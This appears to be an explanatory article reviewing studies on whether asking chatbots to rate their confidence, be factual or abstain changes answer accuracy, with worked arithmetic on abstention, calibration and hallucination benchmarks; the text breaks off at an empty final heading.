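# Does Asking an AI to Rate Its Own Reliability Make Its Answers More Accurate?

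## What users ask for and what can change in the answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. A plausible but false answer is usually called a hallucination. Some users try to prevent hallucinations by adding an instruction to their question, such as "rate your confidence", "be factual" or "do not make things up". The answer often looks different afterwards, but it may not be more accurate. Researchers can test whether accuracy improves by asking the same model the same questions with and without the instruction.

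In TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT ‘What are you unsure about?’*, from September 2026, Eric Hal Schwartz recommends following up any ordinary answer with the question "What are you unsure about in your answer?" He reports that ChatGPT often pointed to an unstated assumption it had made earlier in the conversation, and he could then supply the missing information.

Other people put the line in the chatbot's settings, usually under custom instructions or personalisation, so that it applies to every conversation. Online Journalism Blog's *Using personalisation makes every AI chat less risky and more effective* (2026) offers reporters a block of text to paste there. The block allows the chatbot to "not know", asks it to mark reliability or uncertainty in categories instead of percentages, and requires a source for every factual claim. According to the blog, these lines won't prevent hallucination, but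 they should weaken some of its causes and make answers easier to check. *Tip*, a short forum post about ChatGPT, offers a standing instruction that does use percentages. It asks for a confidence figure at the end of each reply, plus a brief explanation whenever the figure is under 80%.

In most conversations, users don't ask the AI how reliable its answers are. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week and found that users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30%. That figure covers all such instructions, so the share that asks about uncertainty can be no higher. Anthropic encourages people to add lines such as "Tell me what you're uncertain about."

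### Four kinds of request

In a self-assessment request, the user asks the model to judge its own answer. Examples are Schwartz's question and the request for a percentage at the end of each reply. A factuality instruction, such as "be factual" or "do not hallucinate", tells the model to be accurate or careful without asking it to judge its answer. Some factuality instructions are more specific. For instance, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends telling Claude to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge.

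A user can give the model permission to abstain by telling it that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. MarTech's *How to get genAI to say it doesn’t know* suggests the wording "If you don't know something, say so and explain why." Anthropic's guide lists this technique first and says it can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no figure.

Users can also ask the model to re-check its answer. In a thorough example from the Anthropic guide, Claude must draft a text, look for a quotation in the source documents to support each claim, and delete any claim for which it finds none. MarTech's challenge, "Are you certain about this, or are you guessing?", falls between a self-assessment request and a re-check, because the model may only state how sure it is or may give a new answer.

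Real prompts mix these four kinds. The Online Journalism Blog block runs to eight lines and contains at least three of them, so a reporter who pastes it in and gets better answers can't tell which line improved them. Schwartz's trick has a similar problem. After the model reveals its assumption, the user adds a fact, and the second answer may be better only because the question now includes that fact. Putting it in the first message might have helped just as much.

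Anthropic's list doesn't include "do not hallucinate" on its own or a request for a confidence score. Nearly every technique on the list gives the model a specific task or gives the user something to compare.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model takes in text and computes which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next. Developers first train it to do this on a huge body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this writing is labeled true or false. A large model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows consistent patterns. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from patterns, so if the date appeared rarely or never in the training text, the model can still produce one that only looks right. Further training turns the model into an assistant and removes some, but not all, of these errors.

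When someone asks a question, the model reads the whole text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If there were only three candidate tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each token therefore depends on the question and on everything the model has already written.

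Researchers derive a model's internal confidence from its output probabilities. These describe which token is likely to come next, which only sometimes matches how firmly the model holds an answer. The two are close in multiple-choice questions. For these, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax to the raw scores of the permitted options alone and uses the probability of the option the model chose. In free text, the same answer can be worded in many ways, so researchers instead ask the question several times and check whether the replies agree in meaning. They can disagree completely. For example, when OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it got three different titles, all wrong.

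A chatbot generates a stated confidence as tokens, like the rest of its reply. When it writes "Confidence: 85%", nothing in the procedure requires it to consult its output probabilities first. The score may still carry information, since training can link it to those probabilities, but that link has to be demonstrated. *Tip* reports that ChatGPT, when asked whether it was right X times out of 100 when it stated X%, replied that it had no calibration in that strict sense. That reply is also generated text, so it is weak evidence either way.

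The prompt is the text that the model receives. It usually includes instructions the user can't see, called the system prompt, which the company that runs the chatbot places before the conversation. Custom instructions are also added to the prompt in every chat. A line like "be factual" is therefore processed like the rest of the prompt, and it can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

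The timing of the request therefore matters. A request in the prompt can influence every token of the answer, while one made afterwards can only produce a comment on that answer or a second answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for the rating afterwards, so the rating cannot change the answer. The model first chooses one of four options. It then sees the question again along with its choice, and rates how likely the choice is to be right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The standing instruction in *Tip* is a mixed case. The score comes last, so it cannot affect the answer, but the request for the score was in the prompt from the start and might have affected it.

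Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model uses this working to break down the prompt and consider several approaches. It can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and the developer interface does not show it. Nobody can switch it off on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the working is ordinary text that the model writes to a scratchpad before its final answer.

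A reasoning model can draft an answer, check it and replace it before the user sees anything, whether or not the user asked it to be careful. A user who adds "Double-check your answer" may therefore be requesting something the model would have done anyway. Results from models that answer immediately may not apply to reasoning models.

### What a request can change

There are five things an added line might do to a reply:

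1. The answer has different content. The model names another city or another date than it would have named without the line.
2. The model abstains.
3. The model revises an answer that it has already given.
4. The reply gains a label, such as a percentage or "moderate reliability".
5. The tone changes. "The treaty dates from 1648" becomes "I believe the treaty dates from 1648."

The number of wrong answers can change only if the AI gives different content, abstains or revises its answer. Adding a reliability label or softening the tone does not correct a wrong date.

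A model's confidence score can change even when its answer doesn't. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took fixed answers to 100 trivia questions from two families of models and asked for the confidence scores again in equivalent words. The scores shifted by an average of 0.043 to 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who trusts every answer scored above 0.8 would have changed their mind about 4% to 9% of the answers.

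Tone can also affect what counts as an error. OpenAI at one point describes a hallucination as a case where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Read literally, this means that a model that starts hedging its wrong answers hallucinates less, even if it is wrong just as often. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI calls hallucinations plausible but false statements, and under that definition hedging makes no difference. Heavy hedging can also be hard to distinguish from abstention. "Possibly 1648, but I can't be sure" still gives a date, but a grader could mark it as an answer or a refusal, and that choice changes the totals.

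Whether a change counts as different content or as revision depends partly on what the user can see. If a reasoning model changes its answer on the scratchpad, the user sees only the new answer. A request aimed at one effect may also produce others. For example, a user who asks only for a confidence label may, by raising the subject of doubt, cause the model to reconsider its answer or decline to give one. We would have to compare answers with and without the request to learn whether this happens often enough to matter.

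### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, which is 70%. A declined question counts as not correct. Its error rate among answered questions is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it chose to answer, which is 30%. Now the user adds a line to the prompt, and one of three things happens.

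| Case | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added line | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| A: scores added, nothing else changes | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| B: the model declines 20 questions | 65 | 15 | 20 | 65% | 18.75% |
| C: the model re-checks its answers | 74 | 26 | 0 | 74% | 26% |

In case A every answer now has a number beside it, and the user has the same 30 mistakes as before.

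In case B the model declines 20 of the 100 questions, of which it would have got 15 wrong and 5 right. This halves the number of wrong answers, from 30 to 15, and lowers the error rate among answered questions from 30% to 18.75%. But accuracy over all 100 questions also falls, from 70% to 65%, so it is true both that the added line halved the errors and that it made the model less accurate. Losing 5 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely the case for drug doses, but not for a pub quiz where a wrong answer scores the same as a blank.

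Case B also assumes that the model is good at picking which questions to decline. If it declined 20 at random, it would lose 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones on average. The number of wrong answers would fall from 30 to 24, but the error rate among answered questions would stay at 30%, and accuracy across all questions would fall to 56%. Fewer mistakes therefore don't prove that the model declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong, since it could avoid all mistakes by declining every question.

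Case C is the result most people hope for. Re-checking repairs 6 wrong answers and spoils 2 right ones, so the model ends with 74 right and 26 wrong, and both measures improve. But the model has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair, so even a low rate of spoiling can offset much of the gain. Here it repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils about 3% of its right ones. At the same rates, a better model that starts with 95 right and 5 wrong would repair one answer and spoil nearly three, so re-checking would make it less accurate.

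### The same split in real models

Published test results show this same pattern, in which higher accuracy does not always mean fewer errors. The results compare different models, so they aren't direct evidence about prompts, but the same arithmetic applies.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and graders mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as the most correct answers with the fewest incorrect ones. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model was two percentage points more accurate but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model chose to answer, o4-mini got about 76% wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%.

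Larger models show the pattern too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Argon's "hallucination rate" is 15%, compared with 51% for Astra. The benchmark's net score adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals. On that score the two models are almost level, with 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

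Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including refusals. This is a different denominator from the one used for the error rate among answered questions. Per hundred questions, the figures above come to about 7 or 8 wrong answers for Argon and 19 for Astra. In the worked example, the hallucination rate is 100% with no added line, because the model never declines. It falls to 43% (15 out of 35) in case B but is still 100% in case C, even though the model has become more accurate and makes fewer mistakes.

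A model can be more accurate than another and still give more wrong answers. On a revised set of questions, Google's later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 58% for accuracy and Argon scored 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon's hallucination rate was also higher, at 11% compared with 4%, which works out to nearly 5 wrong answers per hundred questions for Carbon and about 2 for Argon. But higher accuracy doesn't have to come with more hallucination. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% while accuracy had risen modestly.

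The term "hallucination rate" can refer to different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra that the post gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis reports 51% for the same model. The tests differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a claim that a prompt "reduces hallucinations" is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and out of what total.

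### Judging the score itself

The errors in Case A did not change, but the scores could still be good or bad. Faithfulness is how closely the stated confidence matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. With perfect calibration, answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, however high or low the scores are overall.

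A score can have one of these qualities and lack another. Zhang and colleagues measured several forms of agreement across 30 models and found that they often diverge. If the model in the example writes 70% beside all 100 answers, it is perfectly calibrated over the set, but the scores don't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. If it writes 99% beside every right answer and 95% beside every wrong one, its calibration is very poor, but a reader who checks the lowest scores first will find all 30 mistakes before reaching any correct answers. Case A could lead to fewer errors in the end only in this way, and only if somebody checks the answers.

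## Correctness: the same questions with and without a request for a score

Case A of the worked example was based on the assumption that the same 30 of the model's 100 answers would be wrong whether or not it scored them. A request for a score might also change the answers, for better or worse, though there is a simple argument that it should not.

### Does the score come too late?

The argument goes like this:

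1. The model writes its answer first and its score afterwards.
2. The model can't revise text it has already written.
3. So the answer is final by the time the score appears, and the score can't improve it.

In one of the prompts in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), the model reasons step by step and gives its final answer before it receives the question "How confident are you in your previous answer?" The paper points out that a rating collected this way doesn't interfere with the original reasoning or answer.

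The argument depends on treating the score and the request for it as the same thing. The score comes last, but most users put the request in the prompt, where it can affect the whole answer. "Rate your confidence" might make careful answers more likely, or it might just distract a weak model.

Step 1 also fails for some formats. *CALIBER* (2026) separates a score that the model gives before thinking from one that it gives after answering. The early score estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, based on the prompt alone, while the late score estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, based on the prompt, the working and the answer. A model that solves seven in ten puzzles of some type should write 70% at the start, and much less at the end if its working ran into a contradiction. The early score is also part of the text from which the model generates its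 answer, so opening with "Confidence: 30%" may make a hedge or a refusal more likely.

Step 2 is true of tokens but not of answers, since a reasoning model can replace a draft answer on its scratchpad. If the prompt asks for a score, the model may estimate its confidence before it replies, and a low estimate could lead it to try again.

So the argument is sound only when the request comes after the answer. Usually the request comes first, and studies of the models' internal activity haven't yet settled whether it changes the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines the activity at the last token before the answer begins and at a position just after the answer ends. Activity at the later position predicted about 75% of the variation in the score that the model went on to state. Activity at the earlier position predicted only about 20%, and altering it didn't change the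 score. The model seems to produce its score mostly by evaluating the finished answer against the question, in a separate calculation from the one that produced the answer. This is consistent with the idea that rating doesn't affect the answer, but the experiment didn't compare answers with and without a request.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that rating confidence and solving a problem can interfere with each other. The researchers identified one pattern of internal activity associated with high stated confidence and another associated with correct answers. The two patterns partly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, but pointed in opposite directions when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. The researchers then artificially strengthened the confidence pattern during these joint replies, a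 technique called steering. The more they changed the stated confidence, the further accuracy fell. To address this, they collected the rating in a separate run. But steering is a much stronger intervention than a sentence in a prompt, so the result doesn't show that this interference occurs whenever a user asks for a score.

### What a comparison can establish

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 200 questions twice, once with a request to rate its own reliability and once without. With the request, 12 answers change from wrong to right and 8 change from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, which may or may not reflect a real improvement.

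The other 180 questions had the same result both times, so they say nothing about the direction of any effect. If the request did nothing, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The usual test statistic is the difference between gains and losses, divided by the square root of their sum:

*z* = (12 − 8) / √(12 + 8) = 4 / √20 = 0.89

Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if its z-score is at least 1.96. The z-score here is much lower, and twenty fair coin tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time.

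These results don't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6, which includes gains most users would be glad to have. If one answer in ten changes, as here, a study needs about 2,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points.

Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change. If 30 of the 200 answers change from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, accuracy is the same, but 60 questions have a different result. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy either. A good comparison therefore reports how many answers changed as well as the net effect. It also reports how many change when the researcher runs the same prompt twice, because some usually do.

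### Thirty open models

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, asking 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, then repeating eight multiple-choice tasks without asking for the rating. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, answering general knowledge questions and spotting a humorous misspelling of a film title. They capped the larger tasks at 200 questions each. The prompts told the models to give no explanation, so these results apply to models that answer immediately.

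Since the tasks offer different numbers of options, they adjust accuracy for guessing. With *K* options,

normalized accuracy = (accuracy − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

A model that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A score of .405 means about 70% of answers are correct when questions have two options, and about 55% when they have four.

| Models | With the request | Without it | *p*-value |
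|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | .405 | .405 | .99 |
| Base models, second prompt | .413 | .405 | .62 |
| Instruction-tuned models | .367 | .370 | .87 |

Base models have only learned to continue text, while instruction-tuned models, like chatbots, have had further training in following requests. Neither group became reliably more or less accurate. For the second prompt, the published test statistic implies a standard error of roughly .016, so the true effect on a four-option task could be anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Because the comparison uses averages, it also can't rule out that some answers changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right.

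The request did lower the average probability of the base models' chosen option, from .617 without the request to .596 with the second prompt and .569 with the first. These differences are far too consistent to be chance, so the request influences the calculation behind the answer, as the objection to the "too late" argument predicted. But an option that drops from 62% to 57% is usually still the most probable, and accuracy can change only when another option overtakes it. The instruction-tuned models showed no reliable shift, averaging .881 without the request and .875 with it.

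For the instruction-tuned models, the two prompts differ in more than the request for a score. The prompt with the request also contains several formatting rules and tells the model to pick the closest option if it is unsure. The prompt without the request is much shorter and worded differently. If those extra lines helped or hurt accuracy, they could have masked an effect of the request.

The comparison also slightly favoured asking for a score. Most of the prompts with the request contain example scores, and Zhang and colleagues found in trials on three tasks that the choice of examples affected how well the models did the task itself. Two examples with close but different scores worked better than two with the same score. The researchers then chose examples partly by how accurate the models' answers were, so the prompts with the request had some tuning that the others lacked. Even so,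 accuracy was about the same with and without the request.

### Current models and one added line

The models in that comparison are mostly small, between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and many are several years old. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) checked recent commercial models in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They mainly study a new type of model that picks from a list of labels and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. They compared such models with 19 ordinary language models on 18 social science labeling tasks, with 7,977 items in all. To get a confidence score from the ordinary models, they added one line to each prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100.

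To check whether this line changed the labels, they ran 16 of the models with and without it on three tasks, with at most 500 items in each. The tasks were classifying the role of a comment in an online discussion, the type of implied hate in a post, and the stance of a tweet. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the median change in accuracy was +0.2 points. Ignoring direction, the median change was 1.7 points, and the largest was 11.4.

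Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the line doesn't systematically help or hurt. Taken over all 48 results that seems right, but the tasks look rather different from one another:

| Task | Median change (points) | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion role | +0.2 | 10 | 4 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Implied hate | +2.9 | 11 | 5 | +11.4 | −6.2 |
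| Stance | −1.1 | 7 | 9 | +1.8 | −6.7 |

A typical change of 1.7 points could easily be noise. On 500 items it is a net difference of eight or nine labels, and if 50 results changed in total, *z* would be only about 1.2. The largest change, 11.4 points, is a net gain of 57 labels. Its *z* would be 4.7 if 150 results changed, and 2.5 even if all 500 did. With 48 comparisons, we should expect two or three to pass 1.96 by chance, but a *z* of 4.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

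That doesn't show that the added line caused the gain. In the text of the study, Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the 11.4-point gain to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but their full table lists it under the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and shows a loss of 2.6 points for Haiku. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K2.6, which has the next largest gain at 9.2, are also the two models whose settings they had to change, because on a first pass both used up their token allowance on reasoning and often returned nothing. If the runs without the line date from before that change, the new settings could explain much of the improvement.

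All eight changes of 5 points or more were in open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5.3, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Llama 4). No change in the Claude and GPT-5.6 models was larger than 4 points. Many companies host the open-weight models. GLM 5.3's answers came from 30 hosts, while Claude Opus 5 had only one. Hosts can run the same model slightly differently, so some labels might have changed even with an identical prompt.

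The effect on the hate task could still be real. Eleven of 16 models improved, though 16 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in five. The task has six categories that are hard to tell apart, and if a model gives two labels nearly equal probability, any extra sentence in the prompt may change its answer, whether or not it asks for confidence. To attribute the improvement to the request for confidence, we would need to compare it with an unrelated line of similar length and run the original prompt repeatedly.

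### Reasoning models that score a draft

Reasoning models are the most likely to show an effect, since they can act on their doubts before they reply. The best test of them comes from *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026), which describes a system for solving British cryptic crosswords, where each clue hides a definition and instructions for building the word. The system solved all seven puzzles of the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship without an error, and faster than any human competitor. For each clue, it has several reasoning models fill in a form with the definition, the type of wordplay, an explanation, a draft answer, a confidence score and a final answer, in that order.

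In this layout, the score comes between the draft and the final answer, so a model that rates its draft poorly can still submit something else. This gives the score an unusually good chance to help. Chatterjee compared a Gemini model's and a Claude model's answers to 463 clues with and without the confidence fields.

| Model | Same answer after removing the score | Same answer when repeating the same prompt |
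|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 98.4–98.7% | 99.7% |
| Claude | 95.9–96.8% | 96.7% |

For Claude, removing the request for a score changed about as many answers as running the same prompt again. For Gemini, it changed slightly more, about six or seven answers compared with one or two on a rerun. Even if all those changes had gone in the same direction, accuracy would have moved by less than 2 points. The small number of changed answers is stronger evidence that the request has little effect on accuracy than an unchanged average would be, because an average can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out.

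There was little room for improvement, however. The full system got 461 of the 463 clues right, and a version that used only Gemini for the individual clues did equally well. Asking for a score might improve accuracy more on questions that a reasoning model gets wrong a third of the time.

Chatterjee also varied other parts of the form, for instance by putting the answer before the explanation. These changes shifted accuracy less than repeating the same prompt did. Presumably these models do most of their reasoning on the scratchpad before filling in the form, so the order of the fields matters little.

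### Different words or different answers?

One published figure seems to contradict all this. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that models gave different answers to 59.5% of questions depending on whether the prompt asked for a probability or for the answer alone.

They were mainly studying how to measure a model's confidence. Using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, they kept each answer fixed and measured its probability after different prompts. As a side check, they collected a second set of answers with a prompt that didn't ask for confidence. The 59.5% comes from comparing the two sets of answers.

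The comparison counts two answers as different unless they match character for character, so "Shakespeare" and "William Shakespeare" are different answers. The same study normally marks an answer right if it contains an accepted answer or is contained in one. By that rule, the models got 49.3% right on three of the four question sets. When Kim and Kang instead required an exact match, ignoring capitals and punctuation, only 38.7% of the same answers were right. More than one answer in ten went from right to wrong purely because of its wording.

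The two prompts differ in more than the probability request. The one with the request asks for the "most likely guess" and gives a template with the labels "Guess:" and "Probability:". The other has no template and ends with "Answer:". For three of the five models, Kim and Kang also generated the first set one question at a time and the second in batches, which can slightly alter a model's calculations. They always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't be responsible for differences between the two sets.

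So the figure is an upper limit, probably a very loose one, on how often the substance changed. It doesn't show whether either set of answers was more accurate. Another of their tests does isolate the probability request. They deleted only the parts of the confidence prompt about probability and measured the same fixed answers again. The answers' average probability was .732 with the request and .663 without it, but the request made almost no difference to how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. Replacing the bare question with an instruction to give a short guess affected the ranking much more. This resembles the result for Zhang's base models in that asking for a score shifts the probabilities, as does most other text in the prompt.

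### Where asking seemed to help or hurt

An older experiment found much larger differences. Fincke, Bibal and Boschee (2024), in *Granting GPT-4 License and Opportunity*, had GPT-4 mark the words in news sentences that report a particular type of event, such as an arrest. Their full prompt encouraged the model to guess when unsure and asked for a confidence score, an explanation and some yes/no questions for an imaginary expert. They removed parts of this prompt and tested each version on 210 sentences about law enforcement and the courts.

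In the table, precision is the share of marked events that were real, and recall is the share of real events that GPT-4 marked. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both precision and recall are high.

| Version of the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | .543 | .667 | .599 |
| Full prompt without encouragement to guess | .540 | .627 | .580 |
| Score for "an event is present", no explanation or questions | .775 | .378 | .508 |
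| Explanation and questions, no score | .417 | .577 | .484 |
| Score for "my answer is right", no explanation or questions | .350 | .448 | .393 |

F1 was .599 with the score, explanation and questions together, .484 without the score, and .508 with the score alone. This suggests that the score may help, but neither the score nor the combination of explanation and questions was clearly more important.

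Some of the gain from the score may come from filtering. Fincke and colleagues calculated F1 at whichever confidence cut-off gave the best result, so they could discard the model's low-rated guesses, which they couldn't do without scores. But GPT-4 also found more of the events with the full prompt, raising recall from .577 to .667. Filtering can't explain that increase because it only removes events.

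Only about a quarter of the 210 sentences contained a relevant event, so the 9-point rise in recall may reflect only a handful of events. The same full prompt had an F1 of only .503 on the whole set of law sentences, so the choice of sentences alone can change the result by about as much as asking for a score did. No version of the prompt left out the score, the explanation and the questions all at once, so we don't know how GPT-4 would have done with a plain request.

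The bottom row is closest to what chatbot users ask for, and it had the lowest F1. In that version, GPT-4 had to rate how sure it was of its own answer, whether or not it had marked an event. In the better version, it rated how likely the sentence was to contain an event. Fincke and colleagues suggest that rating its own answer adds a logical step, because the model has to judge its response as well as the sentence. This is plausible, but it comes from one small test of a model that is now several generations old.

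Smaller models may have more trouble with an elaborate rating scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven models with a plain numeric rating and with a choice of ten confidence categories. The categories didn't make the ratings more informative, and they "disrupted task performance". A model that struggles to follow instructions may answer less accurately when it also has to handle a complicated reply format. If so, a simpler rating request might avoid the problem.

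All of these experiments use short answers: an option letter, a label, a marked word, a crossword entry or a brief guess. People often ask chatbots for several paragraphs containing dozens of claims, and a request for confidence can change an answer of that length in more ways. The model could drop a doubtful detail or replace an exact date with a decade, and the reply might then contain fewer errors because it gives less information. Kim and Kang list long answers and reasoning before the answer among the cases that still need testing. Chatterjee's crosswords cover reasoning, but only for answers of a few words.

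## Instructions to be factual: fewer mistakes or more declined questions

Asking for a score usually barely changes accuracy. Instructions like "be factual", "do not hallucinate" and "make no mistakes" are meant to improve it directly. According to the newsletter post *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, people put "make no mistakes" in system prompts, in the rules files of the coding tool Cursor and at the top of every chat, but it has no effect.

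Telling a model to "be factual" doesn't give it knowledge it never learned, such as a stranger's birthday, but it could still reduce the number of wrong answers. A reasoning model might work on the question for longer, or look the answer up if it has a search tool. The model might also require more certainty before it answers, and so decline questions on which it would otherwise have guessed. Or the instruction might only make the model sound more careful.

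OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions can't be answered by a model of any size, but argues that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. If that's right, a good factuality instruction should work mainly by making the model say "I don't know" more often.

### Can a model obey "do not hallucinate"?

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, at first found the instruction silly and then changed his mind. In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* (2024), a short note he posted as yoavg, he argues that a model needs two things to follow any instruction:

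1. It must be able to do the task. In this case, something inside the model has to differ between recalling a fact and making one up, and the model has to be able to act on that difference.
2. It must connect the words of the instruction to that ability.

Goldberg thinks developers can easily train the connection if the ability exists. They would show the model pairs of replies to prompts that contain "don't hallucinate" and reward the reply that invents nothing. He expects recent commercial models have had such training because the term is so popular. As evidence for the ability, he points to studies that used a model's internal activity to infer whether it was "lying" or whether a question was unanswerable. If researchers can extract this information, he sees no reason the model couldn't use it too.

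I would put the weight of the argument on that last step, were it not that "could use" is all Goldberg claims.

A model's internal activity can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes, so only experiments can show whether the model uses it.

Goldberg also suggests a way to reduce mistakes without declining any questions. In the earlier example, three candidate tokens had probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Suppose training has taught the model to double the raw scores behind these probabilities whenever the prompt contains "do not hallucinate". The probabilities become 98%, 2% and 0.2%, so a random draw picks something other than the most likely token about one time in 50 instead of one time in six. This improves accuracy if the most likely token is right, but makes a mistake more likely if it is wrong.

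Commenters on the note raise two objections. One argues that a language model only manipulates symbols, and that no adjustment to the symbols can reveal which of many possible worlds is the real one. But the instruction only requires the model to detect when its training text left a question open, which is a fact about the model rather than the world. Another commenter warns that the word "hallucinate" might itself cause more hallucinations, and recommends other wording. This is a reason to test several wordings, not an argument against factuality instructions in general.

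A third commenter reports using the instruction "with much success", especially with larger models. However, this person also supplies source material, has the model review its own output and lets it reject bad input, so the instruction may have contributed little to that success.

Goldberg wondered why, if models can hallucinate less on request, developers don't train them to do so all the time. He guessed that it might have some undesirable side effect. OpenAI proposed one in 2025, arguing that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument and reviews ten influential benchmarks, only one of which gives any credit for "I don't know". Even there, a refusal might score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. A model that never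 guessed would therefore look worse on most published comparisons. Kalai and colleagues describe current models as "always in exam mode". If they are right, "do not hallucinate" could help by telling the model that it isn't taking an exam.

### When an answer is worth the risk

How cautious should a model be? Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, then answering earns on average

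*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Call this threshold *t*. Solving for the penalty gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

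Applied to the earlier worked example of 100 questions, several penalties give these scores:

| Case | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added line | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Declines 20 questions | 65 | 50 | 20 | −70 |
| Re-checks its answers | 74 | 48 | −4 | −160 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Re-checking is best if there is no penalty for wrong answers. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.8 points, declining 20 questions is better. With a penalty of 9, the model would do best to decline every question, unless it could pick out the answers it was nearly certain of. The instruction "be factual" doesn't specify which penalty applies, so the model has to guess how much caution the user wants.

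The rule also requires the model to know *p* at least roughly. In *BAS* (2026), Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested what would happen if twelve models answered only when their stated confidence reached the threshold, and averaged the points over every threshold from 0 to 1. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, all twelve had a negative average, so they would have done better by declining every question. Several had positive averages on multiple-choice medical questions. A model that overstates its confidence this much could follow a threshold instruction exactly and still guess far too often.

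### A cautious prompt and what it cost

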